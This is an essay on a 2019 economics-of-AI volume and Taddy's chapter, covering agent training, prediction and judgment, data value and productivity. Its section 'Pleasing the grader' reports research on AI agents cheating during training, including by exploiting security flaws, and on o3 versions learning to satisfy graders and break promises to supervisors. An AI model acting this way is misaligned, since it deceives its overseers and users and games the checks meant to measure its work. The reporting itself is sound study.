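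AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, practise in simulated environments. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires a task's checking program to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a correctly finished one. *Tev* (2026) presents a way to build tasks backwards. A program creates a set of files known to be correct, introduces errors, and later scores the agent's work against the correct version. Training on a collection of 1,170 such environments improved several open models, including on tasks from outside the collection.

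DeepSeek automates much of this work. Some of its agents turn existing software projects into tasks, others attempt them, and another checks the results for errors and loopholes. The company reports that it did not change the learning algorithm and that nearly all the gains from this stage of training came from better tasks and environments. This strongly supports Taddy's decision to treat data generation as a separate pillar of AI. He also foresaw the value of simulation, where a failed attempt uses only computation and avoids the cost of experimenting on real customers.

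For tasks of this kind, a developer can use computation to generate new training data, which partly restores the case for Taddy's view that computation is the binding constraint. But this works only where the developer can reliably score the result.

### Pleasing the grader

Taddy takes the reward as given in his formulas, and the chapter does not discuss what happens when the reward differs from what people want. This could happen in his own example, where the reward is a click but the website's owner may want customers who come back. Thompson sampling will learn to show a misleading ad if that ad gets more clicks.

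The risk is greater for agents that can affect how their work is scored. DeepSeek frequently saw its agents try to cheat during training, in some cases by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws. A model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader (the process that scores its output) rewards and doing that, regardless of what users or developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If a model follows the grader,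 its two copies will use each style at very different rates. Across 14 coding tests, this difference grew from the early to the late versions. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

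| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as in the 87% condition, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when the documents described honesty as what the grader rewards.

The evidence comes from a single training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. The experiments also provide little evidence about finished products, which go through safety training. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training is enough to remove the tendency. Whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues its developers' aims. Out-of-sample validation cannot distinguish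 them if the same grader scores the new cases.

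## The chapter's economic claims and its place in the volume

In their introduction to the 2019 volume, Agrawal and colleagues separate three meanings of "AI": machine learning, which they treat as a tool for prediction; artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that equal or exceed human intelligence; and automation. They write that most chapters use the first meaning. Taddy uses the term more broadly, treating prediction as only one component of "a true artificial intelligence".

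The volume treats automation as a possible consequence of AI, not as AI itself. Much of the book is still about automation, because economists had little data on AI and used data on factory robots instead. No chapter focuses on artificial general intelligence, though several discuss how it would affect the economy.

When the other chapters' authors ask what happens as AI gets cheaper, they usually mean cheaper predictors, which Taddy would call parts of an AI system rather than AI itself.

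### Prediction and judgment

Chapter 3, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), develops the narrower definition furthest. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue there that cheap prediction makes human judgment more valuable. They define judgment as working out how good or bad each possible result of a decision would be. Economic models usually assume that people already know this, but in the chapter's model people have to spend time and effort to find out. For example, a bank can predict the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer.

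A simplified medical case shows how their model works. A patient has one of two diseases, each equally likely. Leaving the patient untreated is worth 6 in either case. For each disease, a treatment is worth either 10 or 0 to this patient, with even odds. Prediction tells the doctor which disease the patient has, and judgment tells the doctor what the treatment would be worth for each disease. Ignoring the cost of judgment, the best decision is worth on average:

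| | Without judgment | With judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 6 | 7 |
| With prediction | 6 | 8 |

Without judgment, the treatment is worth 5 on average for either disease, so the doctor never uses it and gains nothing from knowing the disease. With judgment alone, the doctor treats only when the treatment is worth 10 for both diseases, which happens a quarter of the time. With both judgment and prediction, the doctor treats half the time and always gets 10 from it. Prediction is therefore worth 1 to a doctor who has judgment and nothing to one who doesn't. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment generally raise each other's value, as long as judgment is not too difficult.

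Taddy also expects better predictors to increase demand for a human skill, in his case experts' ability to divide a problem into prediction tasks. The skill in chapter 3 is deciding what the results are worth, a step Taddy leaves out because his formulas take the reward as given. That skill may also stay in demand longer, since language models can now do much of the dividing.

Agrawal and colleagues allow that machines may take over some complex work. Programmers can build judgment into a machine when they already know the best action in each situation, as with much of driving. The authors speculate that machines will handle common situations, for which someone has worked out what to do, and the rarest ones, for which nobody can predict well and a default rule is the best available. People would handle those in between.

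### A method of invention

In chapter 4, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) divide AI by technique into robotics, symbolic systems (the older AI based on rules of logic) and deep learning. They argue that deep learning has the most potential to change how research works.

Cockburn and colleagues model their argument on the economist Zvi Griliches's study of hybrid corn. Griliches called the breeding technique "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to create new varieties for many places. Cockburn and colleagues think deep learning could have a similar effect in any field where researchers need to classify or predict. One of their examples is Atomwise, a start-up that uses neural networks to predict how molecules will act in the body, which helps chemists decide what to test. No drug found this way had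 reached the market when they wrote. They also collected AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015, and found that publications on learning methods shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009.

Taddy's distinction between predictors and AI systems makes little difference to this argument. A network that screens molecules is only a predictor in his terms, but it can speed up research without anyone building it into a system that does a chemist's whole job.

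### Influence on the volume and on later work

Taddy shares several ideas with these chapters, but there is little evidence that the ideas came from him. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty* (2017), a draft of chapter 3, already treats recent AI as improved prediction. It is dated 25 August 2017, before the conference and about six months before Taddy's working paper. Athey's preliminary draft of chapter 21, *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2017), dates from that September.

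The volume's author index, in *List of contributors, indexes* (2019), lists only three pages for Taddy. Page 83 is in his own chapter, where he cites one of his earlier papers. Pages 526 and 527 are in Athey's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2019), where she cites a 2016 paper by Hartford, Lewis and Taddy on neural networks and instrumental variables. Her reference list also includes a 2017 paper on grocery shopping that Taddy co-wrote, but not his chapter.

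Economists use instrumental variables to estimate cause and effect from misleading records, such as those of the shop that discounts ice cream only in cold weeks. An instrument is something that changes the price without otherwise affecting demand, such as a rise in the cost of milk. An economist can estimate how customers respond to price by using only the price changes that the instrument causes.

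Athey points out that a model built this way will often fit ordinary test data worse than a plain predictor. Out-of-sample validation, which Taddy credits with much of machine learning's progress, can therefore favour the wrong model when the goal is to predict what would happen if a company changed its prices. Taddy knows this problem well, and the 2016 paper is a good example of the work he recommends to economists, who would use economic reasoning to set up the problem and neural networks to do the fitting. Athey's citations are evidence that she used his research, but they don't show whether she used his primer.

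The index is an imperfect guide to where the book mentions Taddy. It omits the pages of the introduction where Agrawal and colleagues discuss his chapter, so it seems to leave out references by chapter number. But the reference lists of chapter 3 and of chapter 16, on industrial organisation, don't include him either. The index also lists no page for him in chapter 1, on productivity, or in chapter 23, which grew out of the talk he discussed at the conference. He may have influenced colleagues in conversation, but the clearest written reference to his chapter elsewhere in the book is the editors' summary of it.

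The chapter had more readers outside the volume. IDEAS, an online index of economics research, lists about two dozen works that cite Taddy's working paper, none of which is a chapter of the book. One of the earliest is *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), in which Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos map the development of deep learning as a general purpose technology. Others are about company productivity, entrepreneurship or health care. Judging by these subjects, later authors probably cited Taddy mainly for his account of what AI is or his claim that machine learning is a general purpose technology.

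*Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the volume's editors, also cites Taddy's chapter. But its reference list includes ten other chapters from the volume, so the citation is weak evidence that his was especially important to them.

### A general purpose technology and a commodity

Taddy calls deep learning "the electric motor of AI". He writes that one sign of a general purpose technology is that it changes both the industries that supply it and those that use it. On the supply side, he points to computer chips. Manufacturers designed graphics processors to draw images, but AI had become one of the main markets for these chips. Google designed its own chips for machine learning, and Microsoft and Amazon installed chips that can reduce computation by using fewer decimal places when precision matters less. On the demand side, he points to new products such as conversational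 agents and self-driving cars.

Cockburn and colleagues list three criteria: many sectors use the technology, it improves rapidly, and it leads to further innovation in the sectors that use it. When Taddy wrote, the evidence was weakest for the first criterion, wide use. Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, reports a survey of 3,000 executives who knew about AI. Only 20% were serious adopters, 40% were experimenting, and 28% felt their companies lacked the technical ability.

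Language models have strengthened Taddy's case. When he wrote, a company normally needed separate networks for images and text, each fitted to its task. OpenAI's o3 could work through difficult medical cases and write software without anyone retraining it for either job. That versatility is closer to what economists mean by general purpose than anything Taddy describes.

Taddy also predicts that trained networks "might become a commodity in the near-term future", as part of a wider contest among cloud companies. A commodity is a product that buyers consider the same whoever sells it, so sellers compete mainly on price. Varian, then Google's chief economist, reports that all the major cloud providers charged about a tenth of a cent per image for image recognition, or about $1,000 for a million images. He adds that software tools made it easy to move small and medium-sized applications between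 providers.

If two companies sell identical services, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price is close to cost. Varian expected providers to try to avoid this price competition by offering faster or more capable services. He doubted better service would work for image recognition, which was already so accurate that customers might not pay for further improvement.

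That doubt applies less to language models. A customer who wants to sort holiday photographs may not care about a small gain in accuracy, but a hospital would care a great deal about a model that misses fewer diagnoses. The company with the best model can charge more as long as customers have problems that cheaper models get wrong. Once several companies' models can do a task well enough, the price of that task should fall towards cost. Taddy's prediction therefore fits tasks that models have done well for some time better than tasks they have only recently learned to do.

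The medical system MAI-DxO provides some support for Taddy's view of the layer above the models. It raised accuracy with models from several companies, so a customer could in principle keep the system and change the model supplier. Taddy considers knowledge of the business the scarce skill, whereas Varian thought the shortage was of people who could manage data and tune the algorithms, and expected universities to relieve it within a few years.

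### What data are worth

Taddy writes that "the value of data is only defined in a specific context", and bases this on reinforcement learning. If a system's rewards are in money, one can calculate how much a new observation is worth from the better decisions it leads to. He suggests that economists who study markets for data should look at how working AI systems already value data.

Suppose a website earns 5 cents per visitor from its usual advertisement. A new one will earn either 2 or 6 cents, with even odds. That averages 4 cents, so the website would not switch without more information. A test that reveals the true figure would lead it to switch half the time, and average earnings would rise to 5.5 cents. The test is therefore worth half a cent per future visitor, or $500 for a site that expects 100,000 visitors and $5 for one that expects 1,000. If the new advertisement could earn at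 most 4 cents, the same test would be worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

Varian looks at accuracy instead, and stresses that each additional observation improves it less than the one before. His example is a program that learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs, whose accuracy rises more and more slowly as the number of training images grows. In their summary of his chapter, Agrawal and colleagues say that accuracy improves with the square root of the number of observations. By that rule, four times as much data halves the error. If an estimate is off by 2 percentage points with 10,000 observations, it takes 40,000 to reduce the error to 1 point and 160,000 to reduce it to half a point.

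The rule comes from the statistics of averages, and a neural network's errors may fall at a different rate. Varian states only the general principle. He also notes that errors in the ImageNet contest fell for years while the amount of training data stayed the same, so the gains must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

The two views are compatible because accuracy and money are different measures. In the advertising example, a rough test just precise enough to tell 2 cents from 6 captures nearly all the value. In other cases a small gain in accuracy may be worth a lot, for instance if it makes a driverless car safe enough to sell. A company therefore can't decide when to stop collecting data from diminishing returns in accuracy alone, because it also has to know which decisions the data would change.

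The contributors disagree about whether large stocks of data protect the companies that own them from competition. Taddy thinks companies with search engines or social networks have "a large technological advantage" in conversational AI. Cockburn and colleagues warn that early entrants could gain a lasting lead by controlling data. Varian is more sceptical, arguing that data are worth nothing to a company that lacks the skills to use them, and that improving a product with customers' data is ordinary learning by doing. Varian worked for Google, which had an interest in this question because regulators were considering whether its data gave it too much power.

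Later events count against Taddy's version of the claim. DeepSeek trained a strong conversational model without having a major search engine or a social network. Much of the general language data that Taddy expected to be an advantage turned out to be available to others. A company's records of its own customers' behavior are harder for rivals to obtain and, given his point about context, may often be more valuable.

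### Productivity

Taddy wrote that the world was "still waiting" for complete business AI systems that would bring a real increase in productivity. Other contributors agreed. Jason Furman, a former White House economist whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, wrote in chapter 12 that AI had not yet had a large effect on the overall economy.

In chapter 1, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson ask why productivity was growing slowly while AI improved fast. They consider four explanations: the hopes for AI were false, official statistics missed the gains, a few companies captured the gains at others' expense, or the gains would take time. They favour the last. Factories that installed electric motors saved some energy, but most of the benefit came when owners could design and locate their factories more flexibly. In the last wave of computerisation, companies' intangible assets, such as new skills and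 ways of working, were about ten times as large as their direct investment in hardware.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because someone can always say that the gains are still to come. Better evidence comes from comparing workers who have an AI tool with similar workers who do not.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) made such a comparison for customer support, the same kind of job as in Taddy's example. They studied 5,172 agents at a company that gave some agents an AI assistant months before others. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents decided whether to use them. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

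Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This fits Taddy's description of a system that learns from past conversations. Such a system can pass on the methods of good agents to new ones, but it helps the good agents less because they already use those methods.

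A person still handled every conversation, so the assistant was not the complete system Taddy was waiting for. Companies evidently did not need to automate a whole job to get a real gain. But the study covers one occupation at one company, and support work suits the technology unusually well because it leaves detailed records and the same problems recur.

A gain of this size can also be hard to see in national statistics. If it reached workers who produce 2% of a country's output, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only 0.3%. Aghion, Jones and Jones give another reason for caution in chapter 9 of the volume. Activities that become very productive tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and growth depends increasingly on essential work that is hard to improve. For example, faster customer support does little for a company whose customers are waiting for a technician to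 visit.
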